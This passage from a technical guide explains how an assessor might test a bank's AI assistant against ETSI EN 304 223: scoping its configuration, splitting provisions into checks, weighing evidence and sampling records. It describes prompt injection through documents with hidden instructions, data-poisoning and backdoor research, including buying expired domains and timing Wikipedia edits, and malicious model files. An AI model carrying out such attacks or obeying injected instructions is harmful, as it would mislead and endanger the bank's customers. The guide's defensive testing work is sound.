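- the documents the assistant can search, and the rules for adding more
- the version of each guardrail, such as the answer filter, and the threshold at which it blocks text
- each tool, its permissions, the login it uses, and whether the customer has to confirm an action

The documents the assistant retrieves belong in the record, although the draft's definition of configuration doesn't clearly cover them. One new document with hidden instructions can change how the assistant behaves, and the draft counts poisoning of retrieval data as a form of data poisoning. If the documents change daily, the assessor can keep a copy from the day of the test and assess the process for approving new ones.

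The bank can identify files by their hashes. It can list every item and its hash in one document, then hash that document to get a single fingerprint for the whole configuration. The certificate can include this fingerprint without revealing the system prompt. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't show how the model behaves, and correcting a comma in the prompt changes the fingerprint completely.

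The bank can't hash the files of a hosted model, so it relies on the supplier's version names to identify the model. A supplier may offer one name that always refers to the same version and another that always refers to the newest release. If the bank's software uses the second name, tests run on different days may reach different models. The assessor should ask for the fixed name and record the test dates and any identifier returned with the answers. Even then, the supplier could change the software around the model without changing the model's name.

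EN 304 223 requires organisations to manage version control for their assets (5.2.1-2), but it only recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3) and versioned APIs (5.4.1-3). A supplier can therefore conform without offering the bank a version that doesn't change.

### Claims that a provision doesn't apply

Telecoms testers have long used an implementation conformance statement, which ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes as a checklist of the capabilities in a standard. The supplier marks the ones its product has, and the tester uses the answers to select tests. A separate document gives details the tester needs, such as addresses and timer values. Before running any tests, the tester can compare the answers with the standard's requirements, a step that iTecSpec's *Definitions, symbols and abbreviations* lists as a "static conformance review".

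A similar form would suit AI systems, provided the assessor checks the answers. Several provisions in EN 304 223 apply only under a condition, so a supplier that marks one "not applicable" should have to identify the condition and show that its system doesn't meet it. The assessor can then look for facts that contradict the claim:

- The bank says that the provision on permissions (5.1.2-6) doesn't apply because the assistant only answers questions. The access settings show that it can read the customer database.
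- It says that it doesn't have to manage the risks of unneeded model functions (5.1.3-1.2) because its assistant handles only text. The assessor uploads a picture and the assistant describes it.
- It says that the developer provisions are all the supplier's responsibility. But the bank assembled the assistant, which makes it a developer under ETSI's definition.

In the last case, a provision may still apply only to the supplier, as the one on public training data does here. The report should then list it as another party's duty, outside the assessment, because "not applicable" would suggest that nobody had to meet it.

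ETSI's implementation guide says that some recommendations may not suit some types of model, depending on whether an organisation built its own model, fine-tuned someone else's or uses one through an API. The guide explicitly leaves out how to verify conformity. The assessor should give a reason for each excluded provision and count it separately from the passes. Otherwise a supplier could improve its pass rate by excluding provisions it would have failed.

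### Open-weight models without a supplier to ask

The bank might instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own servers. The bank could then hash the files, keep the same version indefinitely and test it as often as it liked. It would also become responsible for protecting the servers. But the developer might not answer the bank's questions, including those about the training data.

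A matching hash shows that the bank has the file the developer published, but it doesn't protect the bank if the developer put a backdoor in that file. CEN-CENELEC's draft also describes attacks in which malicious code hidden in a model runs when someone loads the model. The bank should therefore scan the files and open them first on an isolated machine.

ETSI allows an operator to use a model that isn't well documented or secured if the operator justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risks, puts mitigating controls in place and shares the documentation with end-users (5.2.3-2 and its sub-provisions). An assessor can check all of this without the original developer's help. A bank that follows these steps can meet the provision, although its customers will still be using a model of partly unknown origin.

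If the bank trains the model further, it becomes the developer of the adapted version and has to document any public data it used. It still can't supply the original developer's records.

### Using a supplier's certificate

A model supplier with hundreds of business customers can't host a separate audit for each, so reusing a certificate makes sense. The assessor first has to compare the certificate's scope with the gap in the bank's evidence. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, concerns how the supplier runs its organisation. If its scope includes the servers that store the model's weights, it can help show that the provision on protecting the weights is met, and it can form part of the bank's due diligence. It can't show that the model resists prompt injection, and it doesn't replace the evaluations the bank has to re-run.

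A certificate for the model itself would be more useful if it covered the same version and the relevant provisions. The assessor would need the full report, because the model's supplier may have passed only on condition that its customers filter any documents they send to the model. In that case, the bank has to show that it filters them. If the supplier refuses to share the report, the assessor can't find out about such conditions and should give the certificate less weight.

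Relying on an existing certificate also spreads mistakes. If thirty banks use the same certificate and the original assessor missed a flaw, all thirty assessments contain the same error. A bank's own tests offer some protection, especially where they repeat a few of the checks behind the certificate.

A vendor that sells the same finished assistant to thirty banks may want a single assessment to cover them all. CEN-CENELEC's report on AI conformity assessment calls this assessment of a representative system "sampling". It can work for the code and prompts that all thirty share, but somebody still has to check each bank's own documents, tools and account permissions.

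## Turning a written requirement into a check with a verdict

Once the scope is written down, the assessor can turn to the provisions, few of which can go into a test plan as written. Provision 5.2.2-4 of EN 304 223, for example, requires developers and operators to "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". Such a policy explains publicly how outsiders can report a security flaw. This single provision contains several requirements, so the bank could meet some and fail others.

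### From sentence to verdict

The assessor first splits the sentence into claims that can each be true or false on their own. Here the claims are that the bank has a policy, that it has published the policy, that the policy is clear, that it is accessible, and that the bank acts on it when a report arrives. A bank that publishes a good policy but never reads the reports it receives meets all but the last claim. Without the split, an assessor who has found the web page may well mark the whole provision as met.

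Next the assessor has to interpret the vague words. "Clear" could mean that a security researcher can work out where to send a report, what the bank will do with it and how soon. "Accessible" could mean that anyone can reach the page from the bank's home page without logging in. The assessor should write these readings down before looking at the evidence, because someone who has already seen the policy will be tempted to choose a reading that fits it.

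The assessor then needs a way to check each claim. The bank's website will show whether it has published the policy. To find out whether the bank acts on reports, the assessor could ask the staff, read past reports and the replies to them, or send in a harmless report and see what happens.

The assessor also has to decide how closely to examine each item (depth) and how many items to examine (coverage). Following one report from its arrival to the repaired software is deep but covers very little. Confirming that all sixty of last year's reports got a reply covers every report but is shallow, because the replies might have been automatic.

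The pass criterion should be something the assessor can observe. For this provision, the bank could pass if it gave a substantive reply to the assessor's trial report, and to nine out of ten randomly chosen past reports, within the time the policy promises. The criterion should also cover awkward outcomes. For example, the assessor should decide in advance whether the verdict rests on the trial report alone or is inconclusive if there are no past reports.

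### ETSI's procedure for connected devices

TS 103 701 (ETSI, 2021) applies these steps to all of EN 303 645, a separate standard that sets requirements for consumer devices such as smart locks and televisions. Each provision has a test group of one or more test cases. ETSI counts a test case as complete only if the laboratory can use it to assign an unambiguous verdict to every outcome it might observe.

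The supplier carries out the first three of the procedure's six phases. It first identifies the device. It then fills in an implementation conformance statement, a type of form long used in telecoms testing, where it marks each provision "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and must give a reason for every "No" and "N/A". Third, it completes the Implementation eXtra Information for Testing (IXIT) form, describing how the device implements each measure it claimed. For passwords, the supplier would describe how the factory generates them.

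In the fourth phase, the laboratory verifies the conformance statement. A "No" against a mandatory provision invalidates the statement, and the device fails before testing begins. The laboratory also looks for signs that contradict an "N/A", such as an update button on a device that supposedly can't receive updates. It can revise this judgement if the tests reveal new evidence.

The fifth phase is testing. Most test groups have a conceptual test case, which compares the supplier's description of the design with the provision, and a functional one, which compares the device with both. ETSI uses "check" for a simple comparison that takes no expertise and "assess" for an analysis that relies on the evaluator's expertise.

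The provision on default passwords illustrates both kinds of test case. In the conceptual test case, the laboratory assesses whether the method described in the IXIT would give every device a different password. In the functional test case, it scans the device for login routes the supplier didn't mention, confirms that the device makes users set their own password where the supplier said it would, and checks whether the factory passwords fit the described method. If the supplier described eight-character passwords that mix letters and numbers and the device arrives with the password "admin", the device fails.

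Several of this method's pass criteria require only that the laboratory found "no indication" of a problem. This is a weakness because a less thorough laboratory finds fewer indications. ETSI deliberately left the tools and detailed steps to the laboratory because the devices vary so much. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) considered both documents too generic to assess devices without further rules, which it supplies in *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701*.

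ETSI has since used the same forms in its specification for home gateways, so they can work for other products. They would suit the bank's assistant in one respect, because ETSI assumed that the laboratory doesn't control the online services behind a device, just as an assessor doesn't control the bank's rented model. But the two sentences a supplier needs to describe a password generator wouldn't be enough to explain what determines whether a language model follows an instruction. Assessors would therefore have less information for the conceptual half of the assessment and would depend more on testing.

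### NIST's determination statements

SP 800-53A is the American counterpart for the controls in SP 800-53. NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) is the current edition, which NIST patched in November 2023. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, derived a set of procedures from it for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information. Their worked example concerns privileged accounts, which let people do things that ordinary users can't, such as changing a system's security settings. The assessor has to determine whether three statements are true:

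- The organisation has defined which staff or roles may have privileged accounts.
- Only those staff or roles have them.
- The organisation requires people with a privileged account to use an ordinary one for work unrelated to security.

NIST calls such sentences determination statements. The one about defining roles is there because the requirement contains a blank for the organization to fill in, called an "organization-defined parameter". If the bank has never decided who may change its assistant's system prompt, it doesn't meet that statement, even if only two sensible people have access. The assessor also has no list to compare the actual accounts with.

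Assessors have three methods. They can examine something, such as a policy, a log or a configuration file. They can interview people. They can also test a mechanism or an activity by running it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. For privileged accounts, an assessor might examine the list of administrators, interview one of them, and then try to change a security setting from an ordinary account.

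NIST lists possible evidence for each method, but Ross and Pillitteri caution against treating the whole list as mandatory, and they set no minimum number of methods. The customer can control the amount of work by specifying depth and coverage. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, an unofficial copy of NIST's text, lists basic, focused and comprehensive levels of depth. A buyer comparing two of these assessments should therefore ask for the depth level of each as well as the findings.

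In NIST's procedure, the assessor records each finding as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". When NIST (2021) released the draft of the current edition, it wrote that control assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results. Each ETSI test case includes the criteria for a pass, so the results are easier to compare between products. NIST's procedure leaves more to the assessor's judgement and can fit a wider range of systems.

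No test cases from TS 104 216 are public, so the checks below for three provisions of EN 304 223 are illustrations, not ETSI's own. They separate design from implementation, as ETSI does, and use statements that are either true or false, as NIST does.

### Publishing hashes (5.2.4-1.2)

Suppose the developer of the open-weight model that the bank might run on its own servers releases it as forty files. According to ETSI, the hashes are meant to let recipients verify that what they receive is authentic.

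The provision requires that the developer has released a hash for every component it makes available, that each hash matches its file, and that recipients can use the hashes to verify authenticity.

Most of the evidence is public. The assessor downloads the files as any customer would, calculates a hash for each one and compares it with the published hash. In TS 103 701's terms this is a "check", because comparing two strings of characters takes no expertise. It is also quick enough that the assessor can test all forty files instead of a sample. The assessor then compares the download page with the developer's asset inventory to find components that the developer sends to particular customers by another route.

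A reasonable pass criterion is that every component has a published hash, every hash matches, and the developer used a sound method such as SHA-256. MD5, an older method, isn't sound because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. One mismatch among the forty files is a fail. The cause may be innocent, such as a corrected typo in a settings file, but a recipient can't distinguish that from a malicious change.

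Two competent assessors could disagree about the word "authenticity". Suppose the developer keeps the hashes on the same server as the files. An intruder who replaces the weights can also replace the hash, and the recipient's comparison will still succeed. One assessor would pass the developer because it released hashes and they match. Another would fail it because the hashes don't serve their stated purpose against that intruder, and would ask for a second copy of the hashes stored elsewhere or a digital signature made with a secret key kept off the server. The wording supports a pass, since it requires the developer to release hashes, but the weakness belongs in the report either way.

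### Controls against attacks through an API (5.2.2-2)

If a developer offers an API to external customers or collaborators, ETSI requires the developer to apply controls that "mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". ETSI's one example is a limit on how often people can query the model, which makes it harder to reverse-engineer the model or poison it quickly. Suppose the bank lets accounting-software firms connect to its assistant through an API.

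| Claim | Evidence | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The bank offers an API to outsiders | Contracts, list of access keys | None, since this only decides whether the provision applies |
| The bank has chosen controls for the attacks it expects | Threat analysis, API design | At least one control for every API attack in the analysis |
| The controls work on every route into the assistant | Test requests above the limit | The API refuses all of them |
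| The controls mitigate the attacks | Estimate of an attacker's time and cost | Copying the model through twenty accounts takes at least 30 days |

Most of this is ordinary security testing. If the limit is 60 requests a minute, a tester sends 61 within a minute and checks whether the API refuses the last one. The tester then repeats the test with two keys that belong to the same firm, and with any older version of the API the bank forgot to switch off.

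A control may work as intended and still achieve little. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* says an assessment should determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A limit of 60 requests a minute per account could meet the first two conditions and still allow 86,400 requests a day. If an attacker needs a million answers to train a usable imitation, one account can collect them in under twelve days, and twenty accounts can do it in about fourteen hours. With an additional cap of 1,000 requests per account per day, twenty accounts would need fifty days. The million answers and the twenty accounts are assumptions, so the assessor should ask the bank for the figures behind its own limit.

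Assessors are likely to disagree over "mitigate", which in ordinary English only means to make something less severe. An assessor who reads it that way would pass any limit that slows an attacker down, including the one that gives the bank fourteen hours. A stricter assessor would ask whether the delay is long enough for the bank to notice and close the accounts.

They could also disagree about which attacks count. A prompt injection sent through the API can succeed on the first request, and a limit on requests won't stop one that does. ETSI's wording covers such attacks, although its example only concerns attacks that need many requests. An assessor who tests only for the kind of attack in the example won't test for prompt injection here, and may say that 5.1.2-2 deals with it anyway. That division of work is defensible if somebody does test for prompt injection under 5.1.2-2.

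### Withstanding adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2)

Provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to turn into a check. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. That makes twelve claims, one for each combination of party (developer or operator), stage (design or implementation) and problem (attack, unexpected input or failure). For the bank, these reduce to six because it is both the developer and the operator of its assistant.

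The four claims about unexpected inputs and failure are practical to test. After reading the design, a tester can send the assistant an empty message, a 300-page document or a picture renamed as a text file, and can cut the connection to the model during a money transfer. The assistant passes if it refuses or answers sensibly, reveals nothing confidential, and doesn't send the money twice when the connection comes back. The tester should also switch off the filter that checks the assistant's answers. If the assistant keeps answering without it, anyone who can crash the filter can bypass it.

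To assess the claims about attacks, the assessor first needs to establish what counts as an attack. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Prompt injection fits this definition, and ETSI separately classifies data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. But ETSI uses the term "privacy attack" for model inversion, in which someone infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs. The bank could therefore argue that this provision doesn't require its assistant to withstand model inversion, and the wording doesn't clearly rule out that reading.

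No single test can establish that the assistant withstands attacks, so the assessor has to connect many smaller findings to the claim. Ross and Pillitteri call this an assurance case, a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true. One way to build it is to start from what an attacker might want from the assistant:

- **Another customer's data.** By design, the lookup tool can only open the account of the customer who is logged in. The assessor calls the tool directly, without going through the model, and requests other accounts. The tool has to refuse every time.
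- **An unwanted transfer.** The bank's app asks the customer to confirm the amount and the recipient on a screen that the model can't alter. The assessor orders transfers through the tool, and none may go through without confirmation.
- **A false statement, such as a fraudster's phone number presented as the bank's.** Access controls can't prevent this, because the assistant's job is to write text. The assessor hides instructions in documents and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It has to stay below a limit that the bank set and justified before the test.

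The checks on the lookup tool and the confirmation screen are nearly as definite as comparing hashes, because they test ordinary code. The assessor needs statistics only for the check for false statements, because only that check depends on how the model behaves. A bank that puts more of its protection into ordinary code therefore gets an assistant that is safer and easier to assess.

The assistant would then meet the pass criterion for the attack claims if the list of outcomes matched both the bank's threat analysis and the assessor's own, each outcome had a check, and every check succeeded. But it could still fail under another assessor, for at least three reasons.

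The phrase "designed and implemented to withstand" can describe either an aim or a result. An assessor who reads it as an aim would check that the bank installed suitable defences against each attack, while one who reads it as a result would want to see the attacks fail. The verb "ensure" supports the second reading, since a bank can hardly ensure protection without finding out whether its defences work.

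Assessors can also differ on how strong an attacker to assume. TS 103 701 leaves out highly targeted and sophisticated attacks because EN 303 645 sets only a baseline level of security. EN 304 223 is also a baseline standard, so an assessor could reasonably test with published attacks and a few days' work. Another could reply that published attacks on language models are often just text, so someone with no skill can copy a sophisticated one from a website.

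Assessors also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a tester hides instructions in 200 documents, and in 30 cases the assistant tries to open another customer's account, but the lookup tool blocks each attempt. One assessor records a success rate of 15%, because the attacker manipulated the model into doing something unintended, which is how ETSI defines an adversarial attack. Another records 0%, because no data reached the attacker. The provision requires AI systems to withstand attacks, and the system did, so 0% seems the better basis for the verdict. The report should still include the 15%, because the system will lose most of its protection against these attacks if the bank later gives the tool wider access.

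### Combining the verdicts

The assessor often has to combine the results from dozens of provisions into one verdict. Under TS 103 701, one failed test case fails the test group, and one failed test group fails the device. If nothing fails but at least one result is inconclusive, the overall verdict is inconclusive. The device passes only if the conformance statement is valid and every provision the supplier claimed has passed. A laboratory can accept an existing certificate or test report instead of running its own tests, but only if the scope, test activities and depth all match what the test group requires.

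The same rule would be hard to meet under EN 304 223. If a good developer had a 98% chance of passing each of the 49 requirements, and the results were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.98^49, or about 37%. Real results aren't independent, since a careless firm tends to be careless in several places. But a strict rule can still backfire, because an assessor who would otherwise have to fail most clients may start to read the provisions generously.

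#### Inconclusive results

In ETSI's procedure, a test is inconclusive if the laboratory lacks something it needs to run the test properly, such as a tool or enough information from the supplier. The bank could get this result on the requirement to re-run evaluations on released models if the model supplier keeps its tests secret and the assessor can't judge whether the bank's substitutes are adequate. An inconclusive result still prevents a pass, which is sensible because a supplier could otherwise avoid a failure by withholding information.

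NIST has no separate category for insufficient information, so a finding of "other than satisfied" can mean either that the assessor found a problem or that the assessor didn't have enough information to decide. The assessor should record the reason with the finding, because the bank would fix a fault in the first case and look for documents in the second.

#### Unmet recommendations

A supplier can pass under TS 103 701 without following every recommendation, but it has to justify each one it doesn't follow. The laboratory checks only that a justification exists, not whether it is good, so "too expensive" would be enough.

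If a supplier claims to follow a recommendation but fails the test for it, the whole device fails. The supplier can then withdraw the claim, add a justification, and pass with the remaining results. This gives suppliers little reason to claim any recommendation they might fail. ETSI suggests publishing the conformance statement with the verdict so customers can see which suppliers claimed more.

EN 304 223 doesn't even require a justification, so the bank could ignore a recommendation without recording why. A scheme owner could easily fix this by adopting the device standard's rule.

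#### Major and minor nonconformities

Auditors who certify management systems usually grade the failures they find. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the system can do its job, while a minor one is a lapse in a system that otherwise works. It would be minor if one engineer out of eighty missed the bank's AI security training, but major if the bank had no such training. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier normally requires proof that the company has fixed any major nonconformity, but it will accept a credible plan for fixing a minor one. Several minor lapses under the same requirement can add up to a major one, because they suggest that the process has broken down.

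Grading works well for requirements on training, records and procedures, where a small lapse does little harm. It works less well for properties of the finished system. If a tester gets a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance once in a thousand attempts, an auditor might grade this as a minor lapse in a system that otherwise works, even though an attacker can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon and the bank's customers would consider the leak serious.

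NIST handles failures separately from the verdict. Under its Risk Management Framework, organisations act to fix the deficiencies that assessors find and draw up a plan of action with milestones. This suits an agency deciding whether to keep running its own system. It is less useful to an outside buyer, who would have to read the plan and judge whether the remaining problems matter.

#### Compensating measures

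Sometimes an organisation can't or won't do what a provision calls for but has done something else that it considers equally good. Whether the alternative is acceptable depends on how the provision is worded. ETSI requires controls that mitigate attacks through an API and mentions rate limits only as an example. A bank that instead uses monthly quotas and manual approval of new accounts may therefore meet the provision without an exception.

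The provision on hashes specifies the method as well as the purpose. A developer that publishes digital signatures but no hashes gives recipients at least as good a way to verify the files, since signing normally involves hashing the file first. Strictly, though, the developer hasn't released hashes. EN 304 223 has no general rule that lets an assessor accept an equivalent measure, so the assessor should record the provision as unmet, describe the alternative, and leave any exception to the scheme owner or the buyer.

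A substitute also has to work against the same threat. Strong security on the developer's servers can't replace hashes, for example, because many people download open-weight models from copies on other websites, where someone else could alter the files.

#### Why averages mislead

A percentage score can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose one bank meets 48 of the 49 requirements and another meets 44, giving scores of 98% and 90%. If the first bank's one failure is that its assistant has permission to open every customer's account, and the second bank's five failures are all out-of-date documents, most customers would be safer with the second bank. Weighting the requirements can reduce the problem, but the result then depends on the weights, and a firm can still make up for a dangerous failure by meeting enough minor requirements.

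Averages can also hide a failure within a single provision. Suppose a tester makes 250 attempts with each of four kinds of attack. Instructions hidden in documents succeed 40 times, and the other three kinds never succeed. The overall success rate is 4%, which might be below the bank's limit, but the rate for hidden instructions is 16%. An attacker who discovers this has no reason to try the other three kinds.

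Scores can help an organisation track its own progress. A bank that met 35 requirements last year and 44 this year has probably improved, as long as the assessment method stayed the same. For outsiders, the assessor should report the number of passes, failures and inconclusive results, and name each failure.

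## Evidence from documents, records, interviews and access to the system

Most requirements in EN 304 223 concern things people do, such as analysing threats, keeping an inventory and rehearsing for incidents. An assessor usually arrives after this work has been done, and has to work out what people did from documents, records and interviews.

### Having a process, following it and getting results

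Suppose the bank has a rule that a security engineer must check every document before the assistant can search it. The process exists if the bank has written the rule down, approved it and made somebody responsible for it. Staff followed it if they have an approval record for each document the assistant can now search. It worked if the engineers caught the documents that contained hidden instructions.

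These are separate findings because any of them can be true without the others. Staff may stop following a good written rule after a month. Engineers may check every document carefully and still miss white text on a white page. A bank can also get good results with no written rule because it has one careful engineer, but those results may not last after that engineer leaves.

The wording of a provision determines what an evaluator must find. ETSI requires developers and operators to "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan (5.2.2-5), so an untested plan does not meet the provision, however good it is. On the stricter reading, the provision on withstanding attacks (5.1.2-2) requires that the system actually withstand them, which approved procedures can't demonstrate.

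Showing that a process worked is hardest. If the bank's engineers rejected no documents last year, they may have received no malicious ones, or they may have missed them all. The assessor can find out more by submitting a harmless document with a hidden line of text and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

### Judging a document

A document is better evidence if the assessor can tell who wrote it, when, and about which version of the system. ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (TR 104 119, 2025) is a non-binding report on what such documents should contain. It distinguishes the thing being documented, such as a model or a training workflow, from the "information elements" that describe it, such as its purpose or the origin of its data. An assessor can use this distinction to list everything in scope and check which elements are missing for each item.

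ETSI expects documentation to be correct for the version it describes, and expects developers to revisit it whenever they retrain or modify the system. It also notes that auditors often need documentation in a machine-readable format. Such a format lets an assessor use a short program to compare thousands of records instead of reading a few dozen by hand.

Most of the report's other quality criteria are about readability. "Consistency", for example, means uniform layout and terminology, so a file can meet it and still contradict the bank's other records. The report's sample data sheet, for a set of 10,000 annotated images of people on construction sites, gives the camera model, the annotation method and a version number. It has no recording dates or hashes, so an assessor couldn't use it to establish that the images on the disk are the ones it describes.

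ETSI also compared existing documentation schemes, such as model cards (short standard descriptions of a model), with the requirements of the EU AI Act. Most covered data much better than they covered the whole system or its safeguards. Documentation also often lacked information about updates, modifications and monitoring. A bank that submits its supplier's model card therefore probably gives the assessor little information about maintenance.

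### What the main records can show

A threat model should predate the design decisions it supposedly influenced. If the bank released its assistant in March and wrote the threat model in June, the threat model can't have influenced that release. The assessor also checks whether the people who built the assistant took part, and whether the analysis covers the tool that transfers money. ETSI requires further threat modelling when a new setting creates security risks (5.1.3-1.1), so the assessor can look for an updated analysis after each new tool in the change log. A threat model can be misleading if somebody copied a standard list of attacks and marked each one "mitigated". A good way to check for this is to ask an engineer what the team changed because of the analysis.

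The assessor can compare the asset inventory with the live configuration, and can also look for unlisted assets in the cloud provider's bill and the list of active access keys. Staff may have rewritten even a complete inventory the week before the visit, so a copy from a month the assessor picks at random is better evidence that they maintain it.

If a log of prompt changes is complete, applying its entries in order to the original prompt should produce the prompt in use today. A difference means that somebody made a change without logging it. Even a log that reproduces today's prompt can omit a change that somebody made and later reversed. If the bank records the full prompt with each conversation, the assessor can look for versions that never appear in the log. The assessor also checks who made and who approved each change.

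An assessor usually learns more from the report of an incident exercise than from the incident plan. The report should give the date, the participants, the scenario, how long each step took and what went wrong, and the assessor should be somewhat suspicious if it lists no problems. The scenario matters because ETSI requires operators to tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems (5.2.1-3), and a rehearsal for a power cut doesn't test that. An exercise that consists only of discussion can mislead. If participants only agree that they would restore last week's prompt and documents, the assessor should ask them to do it on a test copy.

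A supplier assessment should come before the contract, or at least before the launch. The assessor checks whether it covers the service the bank actually uses and whether anyone followed up on bad answers. Many such assessments are questionnaires, which ETSI considers consistent and easy to analyse but poor at capturing detail. The person who filled one in may also work in sales and have an interest in giving favourable answers. If the supplier provides a SOC 2 report, a common type of audit report on service companies, the assessor should check whether it is Type 1, which covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date, or Type 2, which also covers how they operated over a period of months.

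Assessors need to be most careful about matching the developer's own test reports to a version, because a genuine report on last month's assistant may not apply to this month's. ETSI's guidance on the AI Act lists signed and dated test reports along with the test logs. The logs matter because a summary can leave out bad runs. If the report describes 400 attempts and the logs contain 900, the assessor should ask about the other 500. The assessor should also ask whether developers used the same attack prompts to improve the filter, because the filter would then do better on the test than on new attacks.

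### The model bill of materials

A bill of materials is a parts list. Software companies use these lists to find out, for example, which of their products contain a faulty library. TS 104 033, ETSI's May 2026 specification for AI computing platforms, recommends that platforms offer a bill-of-materials service for models. The list can include the training and test datasets, any pretrained model the developer started from, the model's structure, and properties such as its accuracy.

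The developer's software sends the information to the platform. The platform calculates a hash or a digital signature for it, using a key that the platform protects, and returns a "proof manifest" containing the result. An assessor can later use the manifest to check that nobody has altered the information since then.

This is useful, but it doesn't establish that the list was true when the developer signed it. A developer who leaves out a dataset will still get a valid signature on the incomplete list. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes the result as "verifiable records of model development and training history". An assessor can verify who submitted the record and that it hasn't changed, but has to check the history some other way, for instance by comparing the list with the files the training job opened. The submission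 date also matters, because a list signed long after a training run is weak evidence about that run.

ETSI links the service to several provisions of EN 304 223, including those on the asset inventory (5.2.1-1) and the audit trail (5.1.2-3). The audit trail has to cover prompts as well as models and datasets, but ETSI's example contents don't include prompts, so the bank would probably also need its prompt log. ETSI has left the format of the manifest and the detailed structure of the entries to later standards, so an assessor may need different software for each platform.

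### Sampling and comparing records

An assessor can rarely read every record. Suppose the bank made 240 changes to its assistant last year, and 12 of them skipped the required security review. An assessor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 26% chance of missing all 12. With 52 changes, the chance falls to just below 5%. Finding no skipped reviews in a sample of 25 is therefore decent evidence that staff usually follow the process, though not that they always do.

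The assessor should choose the sample and draw it from a list that the review process didn't create. If the assessor selects from the file of completed reviews, every change in the sample will have a review. The system that installs changes on the bank's servers provides a better list. The assessor may also want to add some changes that look risky, such as those made late at night or just before a release. The assessor should report these separately, because their failure rate doesn't represent the whole year.

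Agreement between records is reassuring only if the records come from different sources. Three reports that a manager compiled from one spreadsheet amount to one piece of evidence. An approval form, a server log and an engineer's recollection are better evidence, because a mistake or a lie would have to affect all three to go unnoticed. If the form shows that a reviewer approved a change at 14:10 and the log shows that the server installed it at 11:00, the review probably came too late, but the assessor should first check that both clocks use the same time zone.

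Interviews help most when the questions are specific, because almost anyone will say yes when asked whether they follow the procedure. An engineer asked to open the most recent change and explain each step may reveal that the reviewer was on holiday and a colleague approved it instead. The assessor should interview staff without their manager present, and ask two people separately about important points. An interview is weak evidence by itself, but it often helps the assessor decide which record to ask for next.

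Logs are stronger evidence if the people they describe can't edit them. ETSI requires AI computing platforms to offer a protection service for AI-related logs, and recommends that the service either prevent tampering or make it detectable. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator with full control could still rebuild the whole chain. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider.

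### What provenance records can prove about poisoning

Records can help an assessor check how developers handled training data. ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2). It recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1). The stated purpose is to let developers find out whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data.

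Suppose the bank trained its model further on pages from a consumer-finance forum, and the forum later announces that attackers controlled it from 1 to 10 May. The bank needs its records of when it collected the pages to tell whether it might have been affected. If it collected them on 4 May, the text may be poisoned and the bank should investigate. If it collected them on 20 April, it is probably safe, provided the forum has the dates right.

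However, an address and a time don't show what the page contained. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put different pictures at the same addresses. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets for $60. They also described an attack on datasets made from periodic copies of Wikipedia, where the attacker edits a page just before it is copied. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but it stays in the copy. A record that gives only the date wouldn't show whether the dataset contains the poisoned version or the clean one.

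The developer can close part of this gap by storing a hash of each page when collecting it. If the dataset's creator also published hashes, the developer can detect pages that changed between the two hashes. ETSI doesn't ask for this, since its one provision on hashes covers model components. Even with a hash, the records can't show that the original page was harmless. They also can't reveal text that an employee added to the training set without a record, although a search for files with no matching record might.

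Reading a sample of the training data is unlikely to reveal poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more malicious documents than the smaller ones, despite training on far more clean text. The backdoor in the main experiments only made the model produce gibberish, so subtler attacks may need more. If 250 such documents were among 100 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one.

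An assessor could test provision 5.2.4-2.1 with a drill. The assessor names a website and a range of dates, and the developer has to find every matching page and identify which models trained on it. The assessor also picks some files from the training set and asks for their records. A developer who can trace the pages and produce the records has met the purpose of the provision, although the model may still be poisoned.

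### What each level of access allows

How much of this work an assessor can do depends on what the developer and operator let them see. The levels of access below are not cumulative. For example, someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but may never see an internal document.

| Access | Provisions it helps to verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and public pages | Published vulnerability policy (5.2.2-4), API limits (5.2.2-2), some resistance to attack (5.1.2-2) | Why an attack failed, and what staff do internally |
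| Settings, tools and logs | Permissions (5.1.2-6), logging (5.4.2-1), prompt changes (5.2.4-3) | Whether anyone considered the risks beforehand |
| Internal documents and staff | Security training (5.1.1-1), threat analysis (5.1.3-1), incident plans (5.2.2-5), supplier checks (5.1.2-7) | Whether the running system matches the documents |
| Training data | Sources of public data (5.2.4-2), checks and cleaning (5.2.1-4.1) | How the data affected the model |
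| Weights | Matching hashes (5.2.4-1.2), harder attack tests (5.1.2-2) | Who else has a copy |

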